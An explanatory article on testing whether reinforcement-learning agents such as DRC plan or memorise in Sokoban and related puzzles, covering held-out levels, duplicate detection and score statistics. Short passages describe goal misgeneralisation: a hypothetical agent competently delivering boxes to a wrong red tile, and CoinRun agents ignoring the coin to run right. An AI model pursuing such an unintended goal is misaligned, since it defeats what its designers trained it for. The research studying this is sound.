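# Telling whether a learned agent plans or memorises: tests on unseen levels of combinatorial puzzles

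## Planning, memorising and the puzzles used to tell them apart

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by giving it a numerical reward for the outcomes of its actions and adjusting it to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Such agents can solve puzzles that people solve by thinking ahead, but the solution alone does not show how the agent found it. The agent may have memorised the answer during training, learned rules of thumb that also work on new puzzles, or learned to plan, which means working out a sequence of moves and predicting where it leads before making the first one. Much of the research on separating these cases has used the warehouse puzzle Sokoban and a neural network called DRC, which researchers at the AI company DeepMind described in 2019.

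### A level that punishes the obvious move

In Sokoban, the agent walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. It cannot pull boxes and can push only one at a time. In the level below, `#` is wall, `-` is floor, P is the agent, A and B are boxes, and 1 and 2 are targets. Either box may fill either target.

```
#######
#---###
#PA-1-#
#####B#
#####2#
#######
```

Box A is next to the agent and in line with target 1, two pushes to the right. The first push makes the level unsolvable. It leaves A just in front of the doorway, with wall beneath it. The agent cannot get below A to push it up or reach the far side to push it back, so it can only push A to the right again. That second push puts A on target 1, where it blocks the only route to B. A third push moves A out of the doorway and against the right-hand wall. The agent cannot push A down from there because there is wall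 above it, so B can never be moved.

To solve the level, the agent first walks around A (up, right, right, down). It then goes right twice, across the empty target 1, and down once, which pushes B onto target 2. Finally, it walks back to the left of A (up, left, left, up, left, left, down) and pushes A right twice onto target 1. The solution takes sixteen moves, three of them pushes. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), who introduced DRC in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, gave their agent 1 point for each box it put on a target and 10 for finishing, and deducted 0.01 per step. Under this scoring, the solution earns 11.84 points. An agent that pushes A first gets 1 point after two moves, but keeps losing 0.01 per step until time runs out at step 120, and ends at −0.20.

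Three agents could solve this level in different ways. The first uses instance memorisation: it met this exact level in training and stored the sixteen moves, or the right action for each position along the route. It doesn't need to understand why A has to wait, and if someone mirrors the level, the stored moves no longer solve it.

Another agent follows a reactive heuristic, a learned rule that picks actions on new levels without forming or comparing sequences of future actions. One such rule, "push the nearest box to the nearest free target", fails on this level. *MAGE* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, includes a more careful rule in its Sokoban instructions, which is to avoid pushing boxes into corners or against walls where they will get stuck. That is good general advice, but it doesn't help here because A never enters a corner on its way to target 1. The rule "fill the farther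 target first" does solve the level, so an agent that had learned it would succeed on first sight without considering any future actions.

The planner predicts what will happen if it starts with A, finds that the doorway would be blocked before B reached its target, and tries starting with B instead. It makes the same sixteen moves as the agent that fills the farther target first, so an observer could not tell the two apart.

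An experiment that rules out memorisation does not show that an agent plans, because the agent may instead rely on learned heuristics. This is a more serious alternative to planning than memorisation is, but the usual framing of the question omits it. Guez and colleagues, for example, describe their puzzles as emphasising planning over memorisation, as if an agent that does not memorise must plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether an agent that seems to plan is really using complex learned heuristics.

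Real agents may also mix the three. *When Remembering and Planning are Worth it* (2026) compares two strategies for navigating changing surroundings. One stores a path that worked, and the other keeps a map of barriers and food and plans a route on it. The map strategy is already a mixture, since it plans over what it remembers. Its finished plan also has the same form as a stored path, a table that gives an action for each location, so anyone who observes the agent only after it has planned sees it looking up its next step. A Sokoban agent could likewise plan its first few pushes and make the rest from habit, or use rules of thumb to choose which plans to consider.

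The difference between planning and memorising matters most when training has instilled the wrong goal. If every training level had red targets, an agent might learn to bring boxes to red squares. Suppose it then meets a new level with a red floor tile away from the targets. An agent that has only memorised solutions has none for this level. One that follows rules of thumb may head for the tile but get a box stuck on the way. An agent that plans works out which boxes to move, and in which order, and delivers one to the wrong place. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) give this worry as a reason for their work. Mesa-optimisers, AI systems that pursue goals through internal reasoning, may learn goals that differ from the training objective. When such a system competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations, the failure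 is called goal misgeneralisation. The researchers hope that finding out how a network represents its plans and its objective will let people detect and correct such a goal.

### Rewards, policies and generated levels

At each time step a reinforcement-learning agent receives an observation, here a picture of the board, and chooses an action. The function that turns what it has observed into a choice is its policy, written π. In a neural network the policy gives a probability for each action, and the agent draws from these probabilities. Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

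G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Guez and colleagues set the discount γ to 0.97, so a reward fifty moves away counts for about 22% of its undiscounted value. A good agent needs roughly fifty moves to finish a full-sized Sokoban level. At the start, the 10-point bonus for finishing is therefore worth a little over 2 points, while pushing the closest box onto a target straight away is worth nearly 1. Discounting reduces the bonus's advantage from about tenfold to just over twofold.

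The network also learns to estimate the return it can expect from its current position. After the network acts, the training program compares the return g with that estimate v and shifts the network's weights in the direction (g − v)∇log π(a), where a is the action taken. If g is higher than v, a becomes more likely in similar positions; if g is lower, a becomes less likely. This strengthens whatever computation led to the better action, whether that was recall, a rule or a plan, so the procedure does not require foresight.

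Researchers call an agent model-free if it has no built-in search and no explicit model of its environment, meaning a component that predicts the result of each action. A model-based agent has such a component and uses it.

A level is one instance of a puzzle, with a particular layout of walls, objects and goals under fixed rules. In procedural generation, a program makes levels using random choices. Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017), in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave their Sokoban agent a newly generated level in every episode. Fewer than 0.7% of 40 million generated levels were repeats, and a billion frames of training used fewer than 20 million episodes, so memorised solutions were of little use. Guez and colleagues instead made Boxoban, a fixed public collection of levels. An agent sees the training levels repeatedly, so it could memorise them,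 but researchers can measure this using test levels that it never sees in training.

### Sokoban, Boxworld and grid mazes

A Boxoban level is a 10 by 10 grid with walls around the edge, leaving an 8 by 8 area that contains four boxes and four targets. The agent moves up, down, left or right. It pushes a box by stepping into it, but neither moves if a wall or another box is on the square beyond. The agent earns a point for pushing a box onto a target and loses that point if it pushes the box off. The episode ends when all four boxes are on targets or after about 120 steps. Details differ between studies. Taufeeque and colleagues use a penalty of 0.1 per step, ten times the usual one, and Bush and colleagues replace the image of the level with a grid of symbols.

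In the puzzle Boxworld, the agent picks up a coloured key, opens a box with a lock of the same colour, and finds another key inside, continuing until a box contains the goal. It can see from the start which key is in which box. Each key works only once, so an agent with one red key and two red locks in front of it has to trace both chains forward before choosing. Opening the wrong box uses up the key and can leave the agent on a dead-end branch. Guez and colleagues used levels with solutions up to four boxes long and false branches of length three.

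Grid mazes are the simplest of the three. In the version that Guez and colleagues used, the generator places 12 to 24 square obstacles, which may overlap, on a 32 by 32 grid. It puts the agent and the goal on random free squares with a path between them. The agent gains 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for stepping on an obstacle, and either ends the episode. An agent that heads the wrong way across open floor can turn around, so a bad choice of route usually only wastes time.

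Sokoban and Boxworld are useful tests largely because mistakes in them can be irreversible. If an agent can undo its mistakes, it may solve a level by trial and error, so its final score is weak evidence of foresight. In these puzzles, one wrong move can make a level unsolvable thirty moves before the failure becomes apparent. An agent that succeeds has to get the early moves right, and researchers can investigate how it does so.

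Sokoban is also hard in a formal sense, as Joseph Culberson of the University of Alberta showed by proving it PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve, given any amount of time, with memory that grows with the size of the problem like n² or n³ rather than 2ⁿ. A problem is complete for the class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be quickly translated into an instance of it. Culberson's proof builds a Sokoban level that imitates a computer with limited memory and has a solution exactly when that computer accepts its input. A fast method for solving every Sokoban level would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists. A short set of rules that gets every level right is therefore also unlikely to exist.

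This theorem supports weaker conclusions than people sometimes draw from it. It concerns boards of unlimited size, as *Looped Actor* (2026), a recent paper that still uses Boxoban as a planning test, points out. A 10 by 10 board has finitely many positions, and a large enough table could hold the right move for each. The table is impractical because there are so many positions. One agent, four boxes and four targets can be placed on separate squares of an empty 8 by 8 floor in about 17 trillion ways, and inner walls add more possibilities, though many of those arrangements have no solution. The theorem is also about the hardest levels. A random generator may seldom produce such levels, and good heuristics might solve many of the ones it does produce. So the size of the puzzle space is much stronger evidence against memorisation than against heuristics.

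### What counts as planning

In classical AI, planning is a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal. Reinforcement-learning researchers have usually also required the agent to use a model of its environment. Weber and colleagues built an agent that looks ahead with such a model by design, so no experiment is needed to establish that it does. One network learns to predict the next picture and reward from the current picture and an action. Before every real move, the agent runs this network forward once for each available action, five steps deep in the standard version. Another network summarises each imagined run, and the policy takes these summaries together with the direct view of the board.

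Looking ahead does not guarantee good play, though. In the two-box level above, box B reaches its target on the seventh move. An agent that looked five moves ahead and counted only rewards would find one point for pushing A and none for leaving it, so it would choose the fatal push.

Guez and colleagues object to defining planning by its mechanism and propose to judge an agent by its behaviour instead. A deep network that has learned from examples to copy a planner's decisions almost perfectly would show the planner's foresight without any explicit look-ahead, and they think that examining its mechanism cannot settle whether it plans. They expect an agent that plans to have three properties. It should generalise to new situations, because a planner can compute an answer for the layout in front of it, while a simple learned function will have difficulty covering a vast space of layouts. It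 should learn from relatively little data, because the rules of a game are often easier to learn than the value of every position. It should also make good use of extra thinking time, especially where mistakes cannot be undone.

These are sensible things to measure, and much of the later research grew out of them, but an agent can do well on them without planning, or plan and still do badly. An agent with a fixed rule, such as filling the farther target first, would generalise to many new levels and might need few examples to learn the rule. Extra thinking time is harder for a fixed rule to exploit, but a network that needs several passes just to take in the whole board would also improve with more of them. A planner can do badly if its predictions are wrong. When Weber and colleagues had an agent choose its moves by adding up predicted rewards over imagined runs, and gave it an inaccurate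 model, its performance collapsed even though it was still planning.

Bush and colleagues return to defining planning by its mechanism, but do not require an explicit model. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They leave open how it makes these predictions. They restrict the term to planning at the moment of decision, which excludes an agent that used a model only during training. The copying network of Guez and colleagues would not qualify either if it went straight from board to move, however well it played. This is the definition that separates the three agents of the worked level, because the agent with a rule forms no plan, and the agent that recalls may retrieve a sequence of moves but never checks where it leads.

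Taufeeque and colleagues criticise the 2019 paper for not defining planning precisely, and they distinguish representing a plan from searching for one. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions. An agent represents its plan causally if a simple model, such as a linear classifier, can predict the coming actions from the network's internal state, and if editing that state changes the actions to match. To count as searching, the agent must also generate several full or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the best.

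The distinction is useful because an agent can hold a plan without searching for one. An agent that recognised a level and loaded sixteen stored moves into its memory would hold a plan in this sense. Someone could read the moves out and alter them to change what the agent did, but it would still be memorisation. Finding a plan inside a network therefore does not settle where the plan came from. An agent might also draft a single plan, notice a flaw and repair it. That meets the conditions of Bush and colleagues, but it is not search because the agent does not compare alternative plans.

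Researchers disagree about where DRC falls, even within one research group. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it holds a plan but does not search. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism in the same network that extends paths from boxes and targets, prunes those that run into obstacles, and lets the stronger of two competing paths suppress the other. This looks a good deal like small-scale search.

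### The DRC agent

DRC stands for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. An LSTM, short for long short-term memory, is a network component with a memory that it updates at every step, using learned gates that control how much old content stays and how much new content enters. A ConvLSTM lays this memory out as a grid that matches the board, and updates each square from the 3 by 3 patch around it, with the same weights everywhere. DRC(D, N) stacks D such layers, each with weights of its own, and runs the whole stack N times before every move. The version that most studies examine is DRC(3,3), which makes nine layer updates per move. If f is one pass through the stack, i the encoded picture of the board and s the memory, then

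sₜ = f(f(f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ), iₜ).

The term sₜ₋₁ matters most for planning because it carries the memory from one move to the next, so the agent can continue a computation that was unfinished when it had to act. Two shortcuts speed up the computation. The top layer feeds back into the bottom one on the next pass, and every layer receives a summary of the whole grid, since the 3 by 3 patches alone pass information only one square per update. A small network at the end turns the result into action probabilities and an estimate of the return.

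Guez and colleagues chose this design because it is generic, whereas earlier researchers had built networks whose architecture copied a planning method such as tree search. DRC has memory and repeated computation, which a planner could use, but no model of Sokoban, no tree of moves and no component reserved for a plan. Guez and colleagues trained it with reward alone for a billion steps or more, without worked solutions or a statement of the rules. The name DRC refers to several separately trained networks. Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps on the symbolic boards, and Taufeeque and colleagues trained another on small pictures with one pixel per square, so a result about one network may not hold in every detail for the others.

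## Testing on levels the agent has never seen

The simplest way to check for memorisation is to train an agent on one set of levels and test it on another. An agent that has memorised its training levels should score much worse on the new ones, while an agent that plans or follows a good rule of thumb should still do well.

### Making the levels and measuring the gap

For Sokoban, the work begins with a program that makes levels. The generator that Weber and colleagues used starts from a solid block of wall and carves out a room along a random walk. It picks squares for the targets and the agent, puts a box on every target, and then plays the game backwards, pulling boxes away from the targets. Every level made this way has a solution, because the agent can push the boxes back along the same route. Out of all the positions it reaches in reverse play, the generator keeps the one with the highest

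score = (number of box swaps) × (total distance of the boxes from where they started).

A box swap is a switch from pulling one box to pulling another. Levels with many swaps tend to make the solver go back and forth between boxes, so the order of the pushes matters.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018) used this generator to make the Boxoban collection, published as *boxoban levels*. They removed repeats by hashing, which means computing a short code for each level and discarding any level whose code has already appeared. The unfiltered set has 900,000 training levels, 100,000 validation levels and 1,000 test levels. The medium set has 450,000 training levels and 50,000 validation levels, and the hard set has 3,332 levels with no split. Researchers use validation levels to make decisions during development, such as when to stop training. If they used test scores instead, they would pick whatever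 happens to suit the test levels, and the final test score would be too high.

After training, the researchers freeze the network's weights so the agent cannot learn during the test, then have it play both sets. This step is easy to get wrong. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, examined the code of twelve projects that used Procgen, a collection of 16 generated video games. Six reported a running average of scores collected during training, which blends results from several versions of the network.

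Both scores also have to use the same rule for choosing moves. An agent can either sample each move from its action probabilities or always take the most likely one. In the Procgen game Miner, Keshari's agents averaged 5.93 points on held-out levels when they sampled their moves and 0.60 when they took the most likely ones, with identical weights. Random play scored 1.17, so the choice of rule determined whether the same agents looked competent or worse than random.

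The generalisation gap is then

gap = share of training levels solved − share of held-out levels solved,

in percentage points. An agent that solves 95% of its training levels and 70% of the held-out ones has a gap of 25 points. A footnote in the 2019 DRC paper by Guez and colleagues words the subtraction the other way round, but they report positive gaps for networks that did better on their training levels, so they evidently subtracted in the order given here. Where a game has no clear solved or unsolved, researchers subtract average scores instead.

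The training and test levels should come from the same source. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their network on the unfiltered levels and tested it on the medium validation levels and the hard set. Those levels are harder as well as new, so a lower score on them could come from either the difficulty or the novelty.

### What memorisation looks like in the scores

*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) reports one of the clearest cases. The agents played a dungeon game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*, in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while dealing with enemies. Agents trained on a single hand-made level averaged 6.97 points on it, out of a possible 8. On the four other hand-made levels they averaged between −0.58 and 0.07, and on three of those four they did worse than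 an agent that moved at random. Agents trained on four levels came close to the maximum on most of them but averaged only 1.91 on the fifth, where the maximum was again 8. Justesen and colleagues concluded that such agents merely memorise sequences of actions. Scores below random play fit that account, since an agent that repeats memorised moves in the wrong maze can keep walking into the same wall, while a random agent still moves around.

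*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020), which introduced Procgen, showed how well training scores can hide a failure to generalise. The agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels. Each episode began at the first level, and the agent advanced through the sequence until it failed. In most of the games the agents became competent at the first several levels, so training would have appeared to progress steadily. Their scores on randomly drawn sequences showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to the game in general. The agents had rarely got past the twentieth level, so they had in effect trained on about twenty levels, and on the early ones far more often than the late ones. The small number of levels probably did more harm than their fixed order.

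A more mixed picture comes from Kansky, Vaidyanath and colleagues (2023), in *PushWorld*. PushWorld is a relative of Sokoban in which objects can have different shapes and the agent can push several at once. For each of seven puzzle sets, the researchers generated 2,000 training puzzles and 200 test puzzles, and added every rotation and reflection. They trained two standard kinds of agent: PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, and DQN, which learns how much reward to expect from each action and picks the best. These are the percentages solved on four of the sets:

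| Puzzle set | PPO training | PPO held-out | PPO gap | DQN training | DQN held-out | DQN gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (5 by 5) | 88.5 | 40.4 | 48.1 | 24.9 | 19.5 | 5.4 |
| Larger puzzle sizes | 93.2 | 71.5 | 21.7 | 61.2 | 61.8 | −0.6 |
| Multiple goals | 5.3 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| All variations combined | 21.2 | 5.7 | 15.5 | 11.4 | 10.1 | 1.3 |

PPO solved more of the held-out puzzles than DQN in six of the seven sets. In one of these, PPO fell from 93.2% on the training puzzles to 71.5% on the held-out ones, while DQN stayed near 61%. PPO had probably memorised a good deal but also learned more that was useful on new puzzles. The gap between the two scores measures how much of the training score fails to carry over, and is a poor guide to how good the agent is on new levels. It can also be small because the agent fails everywhere, as with multiple goals. Kansky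 and colleagues nevertheless take DQN's small gaps as a sign that what it learned transfers better between puzzles.

Some recent agents still memorise their training levels. Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels of Heist, a Procgen maze game with locks and keys. Heist gives 10 points for a finished level and nothing otherwise, so the average score shows what share of levels the agents finished. After 25 million steps, they finished about 69% of their training levels, compared with 35% for random play on the same levels. On held-out levels they finished 30%, compared with 32% for random play, so training had not measurably improved their performance on levels they hadn't seen.

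Without the comparison with random play, 30% might have looked like modest skill. The comparison matters less in Sokoban because random moves almost never solve a level, as Weber and colleagues note.

*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports PPO agents that performed consistently well in their training environment but poorly on unseen levels. However, its unseen levels had different masses, friction or gravity, so the agents faced changed physics as well as new levels.

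A large gap shows that what the agent learned depends on its training levels, but it does not prove that the agent has stored whole solutions. If the key happened to lie in the left half of all four Zelda training levels, an agent could have learned to go left for the key. That rule of thumb would fail on other levels just as a stored route would. Finding out what form the agent's knowledge takes requires other tests.

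### Duplicates, rotations and reflections

A held-out level doesn't test generalisation if the training set contains a copy of it. Copies raise the held-out score and shrink the gap between training and held-out scores, which makes an agent that memorises look better at generalising than it is.

Test levels can repeat training levels even when the number of possible levels is huge. Weber and colleagues reported that under 0.7% of their 40 million levels were repeats, which allows for up to 280,000. If the generator drew evenly from the 17 trillion arrangements possible on an open floor, there would be only about fifty repeats. So if the true rate is anywhere near 0.7%, the generator makes some levels far more often than others, and researchers have to check for duplicates.

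Hashing leaves few exact copies in Boxoban. The unfiltered and medium sets still share 120 levels because Guez and colleagues generated the medium levels separately. Even if all 120 were among the 50,000 medium validation levels, they would make up 0.24% of that set.

Ordinary hashing does miss rotated and mirrored copies, since these have different codes. A square level has eight versions: four rotations, and the mirror image of each. To compare levels regardless of orientation, one can reduce all eight to a single standard form. Take a room with a 3 by 3 floor whose top row holds the agent P, a box B and a target T. Reading the floor row by row gives `PBT------`, and the eight versions are:

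```
PBT------   as drawn
TBP------   mirrored left to right
------PBT   mirrored top to bottom
------TBP   turned by 180 degrees
--P--B--T   turned clockwise
T--B--P--   turned anticlockwise
P--B--T--   mirrored across one diagonal
--T--B--P   mirrored across the other diagonal
```

Now sort them alphabetically, with the dash before all letters, and keep the first one, `------PBT`. Starting from any other version produces the same eight strings and therefore the same result. In symbols, if s is the level and g runs over the eight symmetries,

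standard form of s = min over g of g(s).

The same method works for full Boxoban levels, using 100-character strings that include the walls and use one symbol for all four boxes. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to Rubik's cube, picking the smallest of 24 rotated versions. To split a collection of levels, researchers can group them by standard form and put each group entirely in either training or testing.

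Even then, shifted copies can go undetected. The same small room, surrounded by solid wall, may sit in one corner of the 10 by 10 board in one level and one square further along in another. Cropping each level to its open floor and the walls around it before computing the standard form solves this. This is worth doing for DRC because most of the network applies the same weights at every square, so it processes the two rooms in much the same way.

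These copies matter more when there are fewer possible puzzles. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Sokoban levels have one box, one target and border walls, on grids with sides of six to eight squares. That allows at most 60,000 layouts, or about 7,600 if rotated and mirrored layouts count as the same, and the paper's limit of eight moves per solution reduces the number further. The training and test levels have different layouts, but a test level could still be a rotated training level.

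Sudoku on a 6 by 6 grid is an extreme case of overlap between training and test puzzles. In *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner*, Komissarov (2026) found no exact duplicates between 1,020 training puzzles and 180 test puzzles, but all 180 test solutions matched some training solution after relabelling digits or rearranging rows and columns. Only about fifty essentially different grids of that size exist, so no split could have avoided this overlap. The same check found no overlap for 9 by 9 puzzles.

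Repeated levels are much less of a problem in Boxoban. At the repeat rate that Weber and colleagues give as an upper limit, a new level has roughly a 1 in 3,000 chance of exactly matching one of 900,000 training levels. If the generator produces all orientations equally often, the chance of a match in any orientation is about 1 in 400. That would affect two or three of the 1,000 test levels, far too few to explain a high score.

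A rotated copy also may not help the agent. The stored solution from the worked level fails on a mirrored copy of that level, and networks can also fail to recognise a transformed puzzle. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) points out that one puzzle-solving network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, treats a Sudoku with relabelled digits as an entirely new input.

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, tested the effect of symmetric copies by training small language models on tic-tac-toe. One split assigned boards to the training and test sets at random, and the other kept all eight symmetric versions of a board in the same set. The two splits produced similar learning curves. The models chose corresponding moves on symmetric boards 56.7% of the time for groups of boards they had trained on and 57.7% for groups they had never seen, so they hardly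 used the symmetry.

The danger is greater when training includes rotated levels, because the agent may have practised on the exact level it meets in the test. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) started from ten tic-tac-toe boards and added their rotations and reflections to the training set. Of the 948 remaining boards, 66 were among those copies, so the researchers removed them from the test. The stricter split is also practical for large collections. *Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning* (2026) uses a Sudoku collection with about 3.83 million training puzzles and 423,000 test puzzles, and no test puzzle is equivalent to a training puzzle.

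### A fixed training set or fresh levels every time

Weber and colleagues avoided most of these problems by generating a new level for every episode, so their agent's training score was already a score on unseen levels. The method prevents memorisation, but it leaves no separate score on familiar levels to compare with, so it can't show how much the agent would have memorised if levels had repeated.

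Training on a fixed set of levels may also affect how well an agent learns. When Guez and colleagues retrained the agent of Weber and colleagues on a fixed set, it solved 84% of the test levels after a billion steps, compared with about 90% in the original work. They give the fixed set as one possible reason, but they also trained the agent's predictive model differently, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the fixed set lowered the score.

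For Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on a fixed set of 500 levels and testing on new ones from the same generator. Researchers can then measure the gap between training and test performance, using as many test levels as they want.

New levels from the same generator share patterns that an agent can learn. Justesen and colleagues trained agents on generated levels of a game like *Frogger*, making the levels harder as the agents improved. The agents won 57% of new generated levels at the highest difficulty but none of the five hand-made ones. They had not memorised particular levels, but what they had learned worked only on the kind of level this generator produces.

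### How far to trust the scores

A test score is an estimate from a limited number of levels. If an agent solves a share p of n independently drawn levels, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Guez and colleagues report that DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the unfiltered test levels after a billion training steps. With 1,000 levels, the standard error is √(0.99 × 0.01/1,000), or about 0.3 percentage points. When an agent solves every level, this formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero. Komissarov avoids this by using the Wilson interval, under which an agent that solves all 180 puzzles in a test could plausibly have a true success rate as low as 97.9%.

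Scores in the middle of the range are less precise. At 70% on 1,000 levels, the standard error is about 1.4 points. The difference between two such independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large, about 2 points, so a 2-point difference could easily be chance. In PushWorld, a score of 71.5% on 200 test puzzles has a standard error of about 3.2 points. PPO's drop of 21.7 points is far larger than that, but DQN's rise of 0.6 points could easily be chance. The rotated copies of those 200 puzzles add less information than new puzzles would, because an agent that fails on one version may well fail on the others.

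When researchers compare two agents, or one agent under two conditions, they can get much more out of the same number of levels by using identical levels for both. Suppose agent X solves 720 of 1,000 levels and agent Y solves 700. On separate sets of levels, the 2-point difference has a standard error of 2.0 points. Now suppose they played the same levels, and X alone solved 50 of them while Y alone solved 30. The levels that both solved or both failed cancel out, and only the other 80 matter:

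SE = √(50 + 30 − (50 − 30)²/1,000)/1,000 ≈ 0.9 percentage points.

The difference is now more than twice its standard error. Hard levels lower both agents' scores, so luck in the choice of levels no longer favours either agent. This cannot make the estimate of the generalisation gap more precise, because the gap by definition compares scores from different levels.

Scores vary between training runs, and adding test levels does not reduce that variation. A network starts from random weights and trains on levels in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. Komissarov trained three networks identically except for the seed, and they solved between 72.8% and 78.9% of the harder 6 by 6 Sudoku test puzzles. If scores typically vary by 3 percentage points from seed to seed, testing one network on a million levels still leaves that uncertainty about the training method. Averaging the scores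 of five networks reduces it to 3/√5, or about 1.3 points.

The choice of test levels can also change the conclusion. Keshari compared two network designs on three random draws of held-out Heist levels. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the designs were equally good, ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a researcher who used only one draw might have reported a difference that another draw would not have supported.

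### What a high held-out score rules out

If an agent solves 99% of 1,000 held-out levels, and the researchers have removed any that are equivalent to training levels, recall of particular levels cannot explain the score. The agent may still have memorised some training levels and use those memories when it plays them. If it also solves nearly all the training levels, the gap between its training and test scores is close to zero whether or not it uses those memories.

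In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), a language-model agent writes its own rulebook for each game and succeeds on layouts from 32 unseen random seeds. This is good evidence that the agent does not rely on stored layouts, but an agent with a serviceable rule of thumb would pass the same test. The paper goes further, as researchers sometimes do, and takes the result as confirmation that the agent learns the game's fundamental principles.

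A new level is also made largely of familiar parts. Among 900,000 training levels, an agent will have seen most of the small arrangements in a test level, such as a box in a corridor or a target in a corner. It could learn a good response to each and apply these responses one after another without considering where they lead. Networks that carry no memory from one move to the next also solve most held-out Boxoban levels, so this is a serious possibility.

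## Why success on unseen levels does not prove planning

An agent's score on unseen levels is not a reliable sign of whether it plans. When agents of known design take the same test, some of the simplest networks, which have no built-in way to look ahead, do very well, and some agents that certainly plan do badly.

### Sokoban scores by type of network

Guez and colleagues trained seven kinds of network on the unfiltered Boxoban levels and tested them on held-out ones. These are the results after a billion training steps:

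| Network | Built-in provision for planning | Held-out levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Memory and repeated computation, but no model | 99% |
| ResNet | None | 96% |
| CNN | None | 92% |
| I2A | Imagines future moves with a learned model | 84% |
| Flat LSTM | Memory and repeated computation, but no grid | 74% |
| ATreeC | Builds a tree of possible action sequences | 57% |
| VIN | Repeats a step of a planning algorithm | 56% |

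A CNN, or convolutional neural network, passes small filters over the picture of the board, with the same weights at every position. A ResNet is a deeper version in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. Both are feed-forward, meaning they run through their layers once per move and keep no information from earlier moves. The flat LSTM has three layers and three passes, like DRC(3,3), but stores its memory as a list of numbers instead of a grid.

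I2A, ATreeC and VIN have planning built in. I2A is the agent of Weber and colleagues, which here imagined runs of 15 steps. ATreeC uses a learned model to try every sequence of actions up to a fixed depth. VIN, short for value iteration network, imitates a planning method that repeatedly updates the value V of each state s from the states next to it:

V(s) ← max over a of [R(s, a) + γV(s′)],

where R is the reward for action a and s′ is the state it leads to. In a maze, each update spreads the value of the goal one square further, until the agent can find its way by stepping to the neighbouring square with the highest value.

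The CNN would count as a better planner than I2A, ATreeC or VIN if we judged only by held-out scores. The ResNet leads I2A by 12 points, about nine times the standard error on 1,000 levels, so luck in the choice of levels cannot explain the difference.

The low scores may come from a built-in planning method that does not suit the puzzle, so they do not show that planning is useless. In the 32 by 32 grid mazes, VIN solved 97% of levels after ten million steps and the CNN solved 90%. Little changes in such a maze except the agent's position, so one value per square is enough. In Sokoban, the value of standing on a square depends on where all four boxes are, which a map with one value per square cannot represent. Guez and colleagues adapted VIN to Sokoban by adding a learned encoder and an attention mechanism, but it still solved little more than half the levels.

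### Whether a feed-forward network could plan

The ResNet may have learned to look ahead without being designed to. Each layer could perform one step of a calculation like value iteration. Early layers might mark the squares from which the agent can push a box, later ones might extend a route for the box, and the last might drop a route that blocks another box. VIN also plans in a fixed sequence of layers. There is some evidence of plans inside a ResNet trained on Sokoban.

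Planning of this kind would be limited, because the number of layers caps the steps in the calculation, however hard the level is, and a network without memory must work out its plan again at every move. DRC can carry an unfinished plan from one move to the next, yet it beats the ResNet by only three percentage points.

Guez and colleagues also compared versions of DRC that all make nine layer updates per move. DRC(9,1), which uses nine separate layers once each, learned more slowly at first than DRC(3,3) but finished with a similar score. DRC(1,9), which applies a single layer nine times, did less well, though it also has far fewer weights. The final scores therefore give little evidence that repeating a computation is what lets a network plan.

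Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, classify agents by how they are built and trained. They call DRC an implicit planner and agents trained with IMPALA, a common method, non-planners. They say these non-planners typically perform poorly in planning puzzles. But Guez and colleagues used IMPALA to train their networks, including the ResNet that solved 96% of held-out levels. IMPALA-trained agents do poorly in Sokoban early in training, so the "non-planner" label may partly reflect when training stopped.

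The 2024 paper also tested how well another network could predict an agent's next five moves. Giving that network access to the agent's internal activity improved its predictions moderately for both DRC and the IMPALA agent. The researchers note that this activity might contain plans, or might describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from.

So the held-out score is weak evidence that DRC plans, whether or not the ResNet does. If the ResNet does not plan, then an agent can solve 96% of new levels without planning, and scoring three points higher is little reason to think DRC plans. Even if the ResNet does plan, researchers cannot learn this from its score.

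### Shortcuts that work on every test level

In some games, researchers have identified the rule an agent learned and found that held-out levels could not have revealed it. One such game is CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to measure how well agents perform on new levels. In every level, the agent starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right, so an agent can do equally well by seeking the coin or by running right and avoiding obstacles. Testing on any number of new levels from the same generator therefore cannot show which rule the agent learned.

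In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and then moved it to random reachable places. The agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

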